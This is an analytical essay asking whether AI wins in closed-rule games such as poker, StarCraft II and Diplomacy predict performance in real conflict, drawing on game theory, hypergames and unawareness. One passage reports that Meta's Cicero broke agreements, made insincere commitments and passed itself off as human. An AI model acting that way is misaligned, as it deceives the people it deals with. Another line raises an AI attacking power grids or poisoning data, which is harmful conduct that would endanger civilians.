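# Closed rules and open conflict: what AI victories in games show about opponents who change the game

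## What is the objection, and what makes a set of rules closed?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have beaten the strongest human players at chess, go and poker, and professional players at video games that resemble small wars. Some military analysts, and some people who worry about AI systems more intelligent than any human, read these results as a sign of what AI could do in a real conflict. The usual objection is that games have fixed rules and real opponents don't keep to them. An army, a government or a crowd of strikers that is losing one kind of contest can start another, and a program trained to win at go may not cope with the change.

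A losing chess player cannot take away the opponent's clock, or even pick it up or knock it over, under *Article 6* of the International Chess Federation (FIDE) Laws of Chess, but a side in a war can cut off its enemy's electricity. After American forces seized Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's leader, in Caracas in January 2026, Donald Trump credited "a certain expertise" with turning off most of the city's lights, according to the Miller Center's transcript of his speech. Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026) reports that former officials and security experts thought the blackout looked like a military cyber operation, though they inferred this from the signs and did not confirm it.

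### What closes a set of rules

Game theorists describe a game by its players, the moves open to each, what each player knows when choosing, what each outcome is worth to each player (the payoff), and how the game ends. The rules of chess specify all of these. Under the Laws that FIDE (2022) approved, two opponents move alternately, and a move is legal if it follows the rules for how pieces move and capture. Both players see the whole board. The result is a win, a loss or a draw, and the game ends at checkmate, resignation, stalemate, an agreed draw or a position in which neither side can ever give checkmate.

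The set of things a player can do is the *action space*. Whatever its size, it is closed if the rules list or generate every action, and open if no one can list the actions in advance. Chess has a closed action space because its rules generate the legal moves from any position, even though nobody has written out all the positions. Scharre (2023), in *AI's Inhuman Advantage*, an essay for the military affairs site War on the Rocks, says a player of the computer strategy game StarCraft II has about 10²⁶ choices at any moment. That action space is still closed, because the software contains every one of those actions.

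Rules also need enforcement to stay closed. FIDE concedes in the preface to its Laws of Chess that they cannot cover every situation, and it leaves the rest to the arbiter's judgement. If a player completes an illegal move, the arbiter restores the previous position, so the move gains nothing, and gives the opponent two extra minutes. A second illegal move normally loses the game. Players can't avoid a result by staying away either, because anyone who arrives after the permitted time forfeits unless the arbiter decides otherwise. Umpires can also restore a position in a wargame, as they did in Millennium Challenge 2002, an American military exercise. In a video game the software enforces the rules, and bugs aside, players can take only the actions that the programmers wrote.

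A *closed rule set*, then, fixes the legal moves, their results, the scoring and the end of the contest for every player.

### What a program gets from closed rules

Closed rules make it easier to train a system through *self-play*, in which it improves by playing very many games against versions of itself. The current version plays both sides, the software records who won, and the training procedure adjusts the system so that it more often chooses moves that led to wins. Then the improved version plays itself again. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess this way without seeing any human games. Every step depends on the rules. They determine the legal moves, the position after each move, and the final result, and the system can't practise without all three.

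Closed rules also make it possible to guarantee a minimum average result whatever the opponent does. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, a player can do this with an *equilibrium strategy*. When both players use equilibrium strategies, neither can gain by changing only their own.

Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example. Suppose a win counts as +1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0, and a player picks each gesture at random with probability ⅓. Against an opponent who plays rock, the player wins with paper, loses with scissors and ties with rock, so the average score is ⅓ − ⅓ + 0 = 0. The average is also 0 against paper and against scissors, and therefore against any mixture of the three, so no opponent can push it below zero.

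If the opponent adds a fourth gesture that beats all three, the same strategy averages −1. The guarantee was calculated correctly, but it is the worst case over only the three replies in the model, and adding a reply can only lower the worst case or leave it unchanged.

Other well-known systems also played under closed rules, including Pluribus in poker, AlphaStar in StarCraft II and Cicero in the negotiation game Diplomacy.

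### The four exits

A side that dislikes the contest its opponent has defined can leave it by taking a new action, escalating, changing the arena or refusing to take part.

An adversary can take a new action by poisoning the data that feeds an AI system, as Lindsay (2023) notes in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, an article in the Texas National Security Review. A chess player cannot tamper with what the other player sees. Lindsay also gives an example of escalation. In his reading, Russia went to open war against Ukraine because its prospects were fading in the "gray zone", which is hostile action below the level of an open military response. The same war provides an example of a change of arena. *Kyiv's power now travels 200 miles, and Russia knows the weak point* (Bellini, 2026) reports that Russian strikes have gutted Kyiv's power plants. The capital's three million people now depend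 on nuclear stations 200 miles away, and the lines in between are the next target. Attacking a city's electricity moves the fighting from the front line to a place where soldiers' skill at holding trenches matters little.

The plainest case of refusal is the conscientious objector, who will not fight at all. In *Homo Ludens*, a study of play, the Dutch historian Huizinga (1949) lists him among the people whom society treats as spoilsports. Huizinga distinguishes the spoilsport, who withdraws and so shows everyone else how fragile the game was, from the cheat, who breaks the rules but still acknowledges the game by pretending to play. He observes that groups forgive the cheat more readily and throw the spoilsport out.

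The distinction between a cheat and a spoilsport separates two problems for anyone trained to win. A cheat wants the game's prize, so he needs the game to continue and its result to count. An arbiter who catches him can take the prize away. That threat doesn't deter a spoilsport, who doesn't want the prize. Huizinga adds that spoilsports sometimes start a new community with its own rules, and he gives outlaws and revolutionaries as examples. Refusing to play can therefore start a different contest, on terms the other side did not choose.

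War fits Huizinga's account of play badly in one respect. He holds that play is voluntary and that a player can suspend it at any time. An invaded country never agreed to a game, and it can't make the invader go home by declaring that it isn't playing. It can still refuse to take part, but the consequences are far worse than those of walking away from a game of marbles.

### The argument, and two claims that people run together

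Set out in steps, the objection goes like this:

1. AI systems won their games under closed rules, and their skill depended on knowing which moves were possible.
2. In a real conflict the opponent can act outside any list that someone drew up beforehand.
3. A skill that depends on knowing the possible moves may fail against moves that nobody put on the list.
4. So victories in games may not carry over to real conflict.

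The economist Thomas Schelling, quoted by the blog Conversable Economist (2020), put the second step as an "impossibility theorem" that nobody, however rigorous or imaginative, can list the things that would never occur to them. He was defending wargames. Analysts working alone are limited to what they can imagine, but a live opponent may do something they would never have thought of.

Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, drew a related distinction between "tame" problems, which science developed to handle, and the "wicked" problems of social policy, which nobody can definitively describe. A wicked problem has no full list of possible solutions or permitted operations, and no rule for when to stop. Every attempt to solve one has consequences, so a planner gets no trial runs, whereas self-play consists almost entirely of them. Rittel and Webber were not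 writing about war, but a commander who has one chance to defend a city is closer to their planner than to AlphaZero.

The conclusion in step 4, the *weak claim*, is only that success in closed games is poor evidence of success in real conflict. People often read it as the *strong claim*, that the openness of real conflict protects people against a more intelligent opponent.

The weak claim can be true even if the strong claim is false. A hospital board learns little from a candidate's chess title about whether she could run a hospital, but that doesn't mean she would run it badly. The strong claim requires a further premise about who benefits from an open action space, such as that people will find useful actions off the list more readily than the AI system will, or that only people can use the four exits. The objection as stated contains no such premise, and it doesn't rule out an AI system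 that poisons data or attacks a power grid itself.

The two claims also need different evidence. A game-playing system that began playing badly after a small rule change would support the weak claim. It would give much less support to the strong claim, which concerns opponents more capable than a system trained on one game.

### Who argues this way about AI

Lindsay gives the fullest version, starting from economics. A decision needs data, a prediction, a judgment about what outcomes are worth, and an action. The AI of his day automated the prediction. A forecasting system can give the chance of rain, but whether to take an umbrella depends on how much someone minds getting wet, which the system can't determine. Video games are easy in this respect because the goal is clear and there are millions of earlier games to learn from. Companies create similar conditions through shared standards,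 stable institutions and law. War tends to disrupt these conditions: data are scarce, the enemy falsifies them, and people on the same side disagree about what they are fighting for.

Lindsay tests this against eight conditions under which machine learning does well, taken from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. They include well-defined inputs and outputs, large sets of examples, clear feedback on a clear goal, and a task that doesn't change quickly. Chess meets these four. Lindsay argues that war has trouble meeting nearly all eight, although he grants that armies tolerate a good deal of error.

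He also cites David Parnas, who raised essentially the same objection decades before AI's victories in games. Parnas, a computer scientist, resigned in the 1980s from an advisory panel of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's missile defense project. Parnas pointed out that fire-control software has to assume something about the enemy's weapons, and that the enemy could change some of the weapons' characteristics on the day of battle. Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions before its first use, and a war of 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for repairs.

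From this, Lindsay predicts that opponents of an automated army will push the conflict to where its AI has no training, attack new classes of targets, spread the war to other regions, or avoid battle and prolong the war. He expects longer conflicts and more civilian suffering, but he does not conclude that these opponents will win. He also thinks AI will do well at censorship, surveillance and internal repression, where strong institutions already supply the data. So he holds something like the weak claim, and his remarks on repression fit poorly with the strong one. He described AI as automated prediction in 2023, before AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own came into wide use.

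Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives concrete evidence of brittleness, though his essay mainly argues the other way. His best example is OpenAI Five, a team of AI players for the video game Dota 2. It won 99.4 percent of more than 7,000 online games, in a version of Dota 2 that excluded some characters and actions. Whenever the game's developer added characters, items or maps, OpenAI's researchers had to perform what they called "surgery" on the model to avoid retraining it from scratch. When a live audience picked a poor line-up of characters for OpenAI Five, it stuck to its familiar tactics and played badly. Human players also found parts of poker that the program Libratus had not worked out, and its researchers patched the gaps overnight. Scharre expects such brittleness to be a serious handicap where the enemy's possible actions are open-ended.

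Scharre still thinks we can learn something from the games. He grants that the particular algorithms wouldn't transfer to combat, but says the speed, precision and coordination they displayed would be valuable there. His opening example is an AI pilot that beat an experienced human in a dogfighting competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It won with head-on gunshots that pilot training bans because they risk a collision, and it had found the tactic without anyone programming it in. Scharre expects armed forces would welcome a tactic that opponents in a game might call unfair.

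## What did the poker, StarCraft and Diplomacy systems owe to fixed rules?

Poker, StarCraft II and Diplomacy resemble war more than chess does, because the players hide things from one another. A poker player can't see the other hand, a StarCraft player sees only what their own units can see, and a Diplomacy player makes private promises and may break them. Programs that win these games have to guess at what is hidden, which chess never requires. They still learned under closed rules, and each relied on those rules differently.

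### Poker and the hands that never happened

Hidden information makes it hard to solve a game piece by piece. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) shows why with a small example. A coin is flipped, and only the first player sees how it lands. She can sell the coin, which earns her $0.50 on heads and costs her $0.50 on tails. Or she can play, and the second player guesses how it landed. She wins $1 if the guess is wrong and loses $1 if it is right.

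The second player does best by guessing heads a quarter of the time. Playing a heads coin then earns the first player ¾ × $1 − ¼ × $1 = $0.50, the same as selling it. Playing a tails coin loses her $0.50, also the same as selling it, so on average she makes nothing. If the two sale prices are swapped, the second player should guess heads three quarters of the time instead, so his best strategy depends on the price of a sale that didn't take place. If he mixes up the prices, he loses $0.50 a round on average, even though every move he sees is familiar. A program for such games therefore has to know about and account for options that the opponent never uses.

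Libratus, which Brown and Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, played two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with about 10¹⁶¹ decision points. As Brown and Sandholm (2017) explain in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, they first shrank the game. The smaller version allowed only some bet sizes and, in the later rounds, treated similar hands as identical, so that 55 million possible hands in the third betting round became 2.5 million groups. Libratus then learned a strategy for the smaller game by *regret minimization*:

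1. The program starts by playing at random against itself.
2. In each simulated hand it picks one side as the learner. At each of the learner's decisions it tries the available actions and follows them to the end of the hand.
3. It compares what each action would have won with the average result of its current mix of actions, and adds the difference to a running total called the action's regret.
4. In later hands it chooses actions with higher regret more often.

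Suppose the program folds and calls equally often, and in one simulated hand folding would have lost $1 and calling would have won $2, for an average gain of $0.50. Each action's regret is its result minus that average, so calling gets 2 − 0.5 = +1.5 and folding gets −1 − 0.5 = −1.5. The program then calls more often next time. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of all the strategies it has used approaches an equilibrium strategy.

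The method needs closed rules for its second step. The program can go back to the same cards, bet differently and see how the hand ends, because the rules determine who acts next, which hand wins and how many chips each player wins or loses. A commander who attacked at dawn can't replay the battle to find out what would have happened if the attack had waited until noon.

In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands of poker over 20 days against four professionals who specialized in the two-player game, for a prize pool of $200,000. It beat each of them and won an average of 0.147 big blinds a hand overall (the big blind is a forced bet at the start of each hand).

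### A bet that nobody planned for

Poker poses a small version of the problem of moves a program hasn't planned for. Libratus planned for a limited set of bet sizes, but its opponents could bet any whole number of dollars. Earlier programs rounded an unplanned bet to a nearby planned one. Rounding $101 to $100 loses little money, but rounding $150 to $100 or $200 can lose a lot.

To see how, suppose there is $100 in the pot on the last round, and the opponent holds either a hand that is sure to win or a hand that is sure to lose. A bluff of B dollars wins the $100 if the program folds and loses B if it calls. The program can make bluffing pointless by calling with probability 100/(100 + B), which is ½ for a $100 bet, ⅖ for $150 and ⅓ for $200. If it has planned only for $100 and $200, it calls a $150 bet at the wrong rate:

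| How the program treats a $150 bet | How often it calls | Average result of a bluff | Average extra won by a winning hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| As $100 | ½ | −$25 | $75 |
| As $200 | ⅓ | +$16.67 | $50 |
| As $150, solved afresh | ⅖ | $0 | $60 |

If the program rounds a $150 bet up, an opponent who notices can profit by bluffing with every losing hand. If it rounds down, she can bet $150 only with winning hands, and the program will call too often.

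In the later rounds, when an opponent made a bet that Libratus had not planned for, it built a new model of the rest of the hand that included the bet, and solved it during play. In this model, the opponent could either continue the hand or take a fixed payoff equal to the estimated value of her best action among those Libratus had planned for. The solution was meant to ensure that she gained nothing by choosing the unplanned bet, whatever cards she held. Libratus repeated the process for each further unplanned bet.

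Brown and Sandholm measured the benefit of solving afresh in a cut-down poker game. One player could bet half the pot, three quarters of it or all of it, while the other had planned only for half and all. Against an opponent who made the best possible use of the unplanned bet, the leading rounding method did 1.465 big blinds a hand worse than perfect play. The best version of solving afresh reduced that to 0.119. For comparison, a player who folds every hand in ordinary two-player hold'em loses only 0.75 big blinds a hand on average, since the forced bets are one big blind and half of one.

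The repair works because the rules allowed a $150 bet, even though the program's plan didn't include one. The program already had rules for what it costs to call a bet of any size, what the opponent can do next and which hand wins, so it could compute the consequences of the new bet. If the opponent had bet her watch instead of chips, or walked off with the pot, the program would have had no rules for computing what came next.

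The mathematical guarantee also depends on the rules. Brown and Sandholm prove that solving part of the game afresh brings the program's worst-case loss to within 2Δ of the best that any change to that part of its strategy could achieve, where Δ is the largest error in the program's estimates of what the opponent could have earned. Those estimates come from the plan for the smaller game. The program has none for a move outside the rules, so the theorem gives no bound for such a move.

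Libratus still rounded most unplanned bets in the first two rounds, using a long list of planned sizes to keep the error small. The overnight patching that Scharre mentions dealt with such bets, and the program did much of it automatically. Each day it picked out first-round bets that the professionals, looking for weak spots, had used often and that were far from its planned sizes. It computed responses overnight and added those that were ready by morning.

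### Six players and no guarantee

With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees its user a minimum result, so Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, judged Pluribus, their six-player hold'em system, by whether it beat professionals. Pluribus learned by regret minimization in eight days on one 64-core server, which they estimated would cost about $144 in cloud computing. During play it searched ahead for a better strategy, allowing for each player to continue with the precomputed strategy or with one of three versions of it that folded, called or raised more often.

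In the main test, one copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, all of whom had won more than $1 million at poker. It won an average of 0.048 big blinds a hand, with a standard error of 0.025, after a statistical correction to reduce the effect of luck. That is weaker evidence than Libratus's 120,000 hands, but Pluribus also won a second test, in which two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of it. Its average win there was 0.032 big blinds a hand.

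So a program can beat experts without the equilibrium guarantee. Pluribus still needed the rules to simulate its practice hands, and the four continuations it allowed for were all ways of playing poker. It also used a fixed strategy regardless of its opponents' habits, so it would not have learned from unexpected play.

### StarCraft's league of opponents

A StarCraft II game involves thousands of decisions, each with too many possible actions for a program to try them all. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes how DeepMind trained AlphaStar in stages. A neural network first learned to predict people's actions from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 percent. That alone produced a program better than 84 percent of human players. It then improved by playing other versions of itself. The training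 rewarded wins, penalized departures from the human-like strategy it started with and sometimes gave extra reward for following a build order from a human game.

The human games mattered because trial and error rarely finds an entirely new strategy. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units does worse at first if it builds aircraft and uses them clumsily, and it is very unlikely to find by chance the long series of correct steps needed to use them well. Vinyals and colleagues found the human data critical to good performance. So AlphaStar got much of its strategic variety from human players, even though its action space was closed.

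Self-play can also go round in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors, when an agent learns to beat its latest opponent and forgets how to beat an older one. To counter this, DeepMind trained a league of three kinds of agent. The *main agents* played against themselves and past members of the league, with more games against the ones they found hardest to beat. *Main exploiters* trained to beat the main agents, and *league exploiters* looked for weaknesses that the whole league shared. Successful exploiters stayed in the league as permanent opponents, so the main agents had to learn to deal with them. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI*, Vinyals credited the exploiters especially for AlphaStar's careful defensive walls, since an exploiter was likely to sneak through any gap.

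Training in AlphaStar's league lasted 44 days and produced almost 900 players. DeepMind ran 16,000 matches at once for each of the twelve agents in training. Of these systems, AlphaStar came closest to practising against opponents who do something unexpected. But the exploiters, the agents trained to find weaknesses in the others, could search only among actions that the game software accepts, so they could not have learned tactics outside the game, such as cutting the other player's internet connection.

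The final AlphaStar played 30 games with each of StarCraft's three races against people on Battle.net, the official online service. It used anonymous accounts and was limited to 22 actions in five seconds. It placed above 99.8 percent of ranked human players and reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races.

DeepMind (2019) announced that AlphaStar had played on the same maps and under the same conditions as human players. Vinyals and colleagues note in a footnote that the game's publisher changed the map pool a few weeks before the test. Instead of retraining AlphaStar, they had it play only on the four of the seven maps that it already knew. People can also restrict themselves to four maps, so this wasn't cheating, but the ranking doesn't show how well AlphaStar would play on an unfamiliar map.

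The test also didn't measure how AlphaStar would fare against someone who played it repeatedly to find its weaknesses. In July 2019, before the Grandmaster result, Brown and Sandholm noted that AI systems had beaten top players at StarCraft II and Dota 2, but that people had learned to beat the systems with experience. They suggested that the cause might be the training methods, which didn't guarantee an equilibrium strategy. Researchers later found exploitable weaknesses in superhuman Go programs as well.

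### Diplomacy, with open talk and closed orders

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate in private, then all reveal written orders for their armies and fleets at the same time. Players can promise anything and break any promise, but the rules allow only a few kinds of order. A unit can hold its position, move or support another unit, and a fleet can also carry an army across water. The rules also determine what happens when orders conflict.

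Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues built Cicero at Meta and described it in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022). They combined a language model with planning and reinforcement learning (training by reward). Cicero inferred from its conversations what the other players believed and intended, planned its moves accordingly, and wrote messages to further the plan. The messages were free-form text, but they could affect the board only by changing what other players ordered, so the planner always worked with a closed list of orders.

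Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league. Meta reports that it scored more than double the human average and finished in the top 10 percent of those who played more than one game.

It isn't clear how much of Cicero's success came from talking to other players. *AI Deception* (2023) collects cases in which Cicero broke agreements, made a commitment it never intended to keep, and passed itself off as a human with a girlfriend, although Meta had tried to train it to be honest. But Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran two dozen further games, with more than 200 hours of human play, and concluded that Cicero had difficulty with deception and persuasion, even though it consistently outplayed people.

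These findings are compatible, because a player can lie often and still persuade hardly anyone. If Wongkamjan and colleagues are right, Cicero won mainly through its orders, the part of the game with a closed action space. That supports the weak claim for Cicero, but it is poor evidence of how persuasive current systems are, because their language models are several years newer.

A program can still find new strategies when the rules fix which orders are legal. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) quotes Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, about Diplodocus, a Meta program for a version of Diplomacy without messages. Diplodocus found strategies that experienced players usually avoid. One was an all-or-nothing German attack on Scandinavia with fleets that were little use in defense. It would work only if France left Germany's weak western front alone. Good players had mostly dismissed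 the idea, although every order in it was legal.

### Stratego and Generals.io

Later programs also succeeded at games with even more hidden information. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges an army, then tries to work out the other's arrangement and capture the flag. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) puts the number of possible states at about 10⁵³⁵. DeepNash, a 2022 program from DeepMind, used a self-play method based on evolutionary theory and ranked third among players on the Gravon online platform. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) quotes Vincent de Boer, a former world champion, as saying he had never before heard of a program that came close to beating an experienced player.

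The newest of these results concerns Generals.io, an online real-time strategy game in which players see only part of the map. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent trained for seven days on four graphics processors by plain self-play, with no reward except for winning or losing. The agent came first in all ten weekly standings during two months on the public ladder. It beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 (about 74 percent) and 32 to 18 (64 percent).

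StarCraft II is a much bigger game, so AlphaStar's 44 days of training aren't directly comparable. Still, Straka and colleagues could use a simple training method partly because their simulator made practice so fast, running at more than 40 million frames a second on a single processor. Nobody can write a simulator like that for a war, because the program would have to contain the consequences of actions that no one has thought of.

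### Which skills need closed rules

The reason for bluffing doesn't depend on closed rules, because an opponent who can work out what you hold from what you do will use it against you, in poker or anywhere else. Pluribus guards against this by working out what it would do with every hand it might hold before it acts on its actual hand, so its bets reveal little about that hand. A general who masses troops where he plans no attack is doing something similar, and he can understand why this is useful without a full list of the enemy's options. Acting on hidden information doesn't require such a list either, since a scout's report can change a commander's estimate of where the enemy is without one.

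Calculating how often to bluff, however, depends on closed rules. In the example of the $150 bet, the answer of ⅖ came from the sizes of the pot and the bet and the certainty that a call would end the hand. If the opponent could respond to a call by cutting off the power, the calculation would no longer hold. The guaranteed minimum result, the ease of running practice games and the repair for unplanned bets also depend on closed rules.

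Robustness to surprise depends partly on fixed rules. As AlphaStar trained, it got better against test opponents that DeepMind had kept out of the training league and that followed particular human strategies. It was learning to handle new combinations of known actions. That skill has some use in a real conflict, where most of what an enemy does is familiar, but AlphaStar had no practice with actions that the game didn't contain.

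Neither a program nor a human commander can calculate the right rate of bluffing in a war, so without closed rules the program loses an advantage it had over people.

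## Can a real conflict be treated as one larger game?

A game theorist would naturally answer the objection by enlarging the model. If an opponent makes a move that the model left out, the theorist adds it and solves the game again. Libratus did this in poker when an opponent made a bet that its model had left out. On this view, a war is also a game, with a very long list of moves.

The reply is right about any move that somebody has already thought of. An invented example shows how much that is worth.

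### What an unknown move costs

Blue and Red play a zero-sum game. Blue chooses action A or B, and at the same time Red chooses move X or Y. Later Red finds a third move, Z. Each number is the amount Blue wins and Red loses.

| | Red plays X | Red plays Y | Red plays Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue plays A | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| Blue plays B | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Before Red finds Z, Blue does best by playing A and B equally often. This mix averages ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2 against X, and also 2 against Y, so Blue can expect an average of 2 whichever Red plays. Against Z, the same mix averages ½ × (−2) + ½ × 2 = 0.

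If Blue knows about Z, it should play A less often. If it plays A with probability p, it averages 1 + 2p against X and 2 − 4p against Z. Raising p helps Blue against X but hurts it against Z, so its guaranteed average is highest when these two averages are equal, at p = 1/6. Blue then averages 4/3 against either move, and 8/3 against Y, which Red no longer has any reason to play.

Blue's result has fallen from 2 to 0. The existence of Z lowers it by 2/3, because even a fully informed Blue can guarantee only 4/3. Blue's ignorance of Z lowers it by the remaining 4/3. Enlarging the model to include Z recovers that 4/3, but somebody has to know about Z first. With other numbers, the loss from ignorance could be much larger, or zero.

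### Small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage distinguished problems in which a planner can list every possibility from those in which she can't. He developed Bayesian decision theory, in which a person gives every possible state of the world a probability, updates the probabilities as evidence arrives, and picks the action with the best average result. Binmore (2007), in *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds*, explains the distinction through two proverbs Savage used: in a small world you can always look before you leap, but in a large world you can cross some bridges only when you come to them.

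Binmore (2017) reports in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that Savage thought it "preposterous" to apply his theory outside a small world. On Binmore's reading, Savage had a procedure in mind for arriving at the probabilities. The decision-maker imagines every piece of evidence she might receive and asks what she would then believe. Her first answers will probably contradict one another, so she adjusts them until they agree. After that, no evidence can surprise her, and updating only means adopting the beliefs she has already worked out. She can't finish the procedure if she can't list all the evidence she might receive.

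Binmore adds that a game is a small world "almost by definition", so he does not object to using Savage's theory there. This weakens the reply that a war is just a larger game, because calling a war a game assumes that someone has already made the list, which is the step in dispute.

Binmore thinks no amount of computing power would let a planner make the list. He grants that experts would have done better before the credit crunch of 2007–2008 if they had tried harder, but he says large worlds are too big for anyone to explore fully. He gives the example of Isaac Newton, whom nobody would blame for failing to consider that a photon might be in two places at once. But Binmore doesn't estimate how many surprises extra effort would remove, so his argument supports the weak claim but doesn't settle the strong one. A much more capable planner might still be surprised far less often than its opponents.

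### When each side sees a different game

In the 1970s Peter Bennett proposed *hypergames*, in which each side may perceive a different game, with its own list of players, actions and preferences, and acts sensibly within the game it perceives. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) illustrates this with a game of rock-paper-scissors in which one player doesn't know about scissors. If the only gestures are rock and paper, paper never loses, so that player has good reason to always choose it. An opponent who knows about scissors can then win every round by playing scissors.

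Bennett's best-known case is the fall of France in 1940. As *Hypergame Rationalisability* (2025) summarizes it, the French High Command saw two options, reinforcing the Maginot Line or reinforcing the north. The main German armored force came through the Ardennes forest, between the two. French generals knew about the forest but thought it a poor route for tanks, so they left out an attack through it, which they could have included. A larger model would have helped them, and the argument for treating a real conflict as one larger game is strongest in cases like this.

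In a first-level hypergame, neither side realizes that the other sees a different game, while in a second-level hypergame at least one side does. In the Blue and Red example, if Red finds Z but assumes that Blue knows about it too, Red's best mix is X two thirds of the time and Z one third. Against that mix, an ignorant Blue playing A and B equally still averages ⅔ × 2 + ⅓ × 0 = 4/3, the same as an informed Blue. Blue's ignorance lowers its payoff only if Red knows about it, because Red will then play Z every time and hold Blue to 0.

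Blue may also get no hint that anything is missing, because its results match its calculations as long as Red keeps to X and Y. *Hypergames and Cyber-Physical Security for Control Systems* (2018) makes the general point that when each side does what the other expects, neither has a reason to revise its view, even if that view is wrong. Years of quiet on a border are therefore weak evidence that a defense plan covers everything.

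Trencsenyi and colleagues note that hypergame theory began as a way of analyzing conflicts after they were over. An analyst who draws the game each side thinks it is playing has to know every move in both games, and nobody knows that during a war.

### What unawareness does to reasoning

A player who has never thought of a move is in a different position from one who can't make it. *Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2012) shows this with two people choosing a concert. She prefers Bach and he prefers Stravinsky, but neither enjoys going to either concert alone. He would most like to hear Mozart, but that concert is in a distant town and he needs her car to get there. If she keeps the car, he can infer that she plans to hear Bach. Lending it would have taken them both to Mozart, which is worth 2 to her, so she must be hoping for the 3 she gets from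 hearing Bach with him, and he goes to Bach too.

Now suppose the Mozart concert is in town, but he has never heard of it. She can make it available just by telling him. If she doesn't, he learns nothing from her silence, because he doesn't know there was anything to tell. He might reasonably go to either of the other two concerts. Similarly, a commander who has never imagined a weapon can't draw conclusions from the enemy's decision to hold it back.

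Heifetz and colleagues also distinguish being unaware of a possibility from being certain it won't happen. In their second example, an adviser sees which of two situations holds and sends a one-digit message to a decision-maker, who must choose the policy that fits. Both lose 1 if the policy doesn't fit, and the adviser loses another 10 for sending a false message. A decision-maker who had assigned the second situation zero probability will change her mind when the message reports it, since the adviser would lose 10 by lying. If the second situation has never occurred to her, she concludes that the adviser has acted irrationally and carries on as before. An adviser's warning to a commander can therefore fail even when both want the same thing.

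To represent such cases, the theory uses many games instead of a single large one. Schipper (2023), in *Conditional dominance in games with unawareness*, describes a set of games ordered by how much each contains, and a player's awareness determines which of them she thinks she is in. Heifetz and colleagues ask which strategies would be best under some belief that makes sense of what the opponent has done so far. They don't look for an equilibrium because it describes a settled habit or an agreement, and they doubt that either survives the discovery of a new move. Their approach narrows the choices, but it doesn't give Blue a guaranteed minimum against a move it hasn't thought of.

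The best support for the natural reply is a theorem about discovery in Schipper's *Self-Confirming Games* (2017). The paper starts with a player who can do a job herself or delegate it. She knows of two ways the other player can respond, but he has a third, which gives him 10 and her nothing. She delegates, he takes the 10, and next time she does the job herself. Schipper calls such a game "self-destroying", because playing it once changes her beliefs about what the game is. Schipper proves that in any finite game of this kind, rational players can go through a series of discoveries that ends in a game where they discover nothing more.

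Schipper's proof doesn't show that each side in a war could keep adding moves until its list stopped growing. The proof starts with a finite diagram of every physical move, which the mathematician knows in full but the players don't. The players also get to play again, and a country that loses its capital to a surprise may not. Even with repeated play, the players may never learn every move, because discoveries also stop when nobody happens to do anything that would reveal the missing ones.

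### Revising beliefs after a surprise

Suppose Blue survives its first encounter with Z. It must then decide how likely Z is and whether to keep its old opinions about X and Y. Ordinary Bayesian updating can't help, because it only redistributes probability among possibilities already on the list. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2010) propose that a new possibility should take its probability from the old ones in proportion to their probabilities. If Blue gave X a 60 percent chance and Y 40 percent, and now gives Z 25 percent, X falls to 45 percent and Y to 30, which keeps the ratio between them at 3 to 2.

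The rule doesn't determine how much probability Z should get. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, expects the approach to be very useful in economics, but he raises a second difficulty. It isn't clear why anyone should keep the old odds, since they were based on a picture of the world that has just turned out to be incomplete.

Keeping the old odds on X and Y can hurt Blue against an opponent who is trying to win. Before Red found Z, its best mix was X and Y equally often, so Blue had good reason to think them equally likely. At those odds, A and B do equally well against the old moves, and B does better against Z. If Blue keeps the odds and gives Z any probability, it will therefore choose B every time. Red can then answer with X, leaving Blue with 1 instead of the 4/3 it could have guaranteed. Blue's mistake is to think Y is still as likely as X, when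 Red should have stopped playing Y.

This isn't quite a fair test, since Karni and Vierø's theory concerns a single person facing uncertain outcomes. An enemy who finds a better plan switches to it, whereas the risks of a disease don't change because a doctor has learned about it. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later loosened the rule so that a discovery can also rule out things that once seemed possible.

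Binmore suggests claiming less knowledge. After a surprise, the decision-maker keeps her old probabilities for the old events and sets only a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each new event. He compares this to an urn with 10 red balls and 20 others that are black or white in unknown proportion. The chance of drawing red is 1/3, but the chance of drawing white could be anything from 0 to 2/3. She then judges a gamble by an average of the two limits. This method represents her knowledge more honestly, but limits that wide give a commander little guidance.

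### Commitments, which game theory did absorb

Game theory has long covered some moves that change a contest. Schelling (1980) devotes part of *The Strategy of Conflict* to "strategic moves", which change what the other side expects and therefore what it chooses. A commitment is the standard example.

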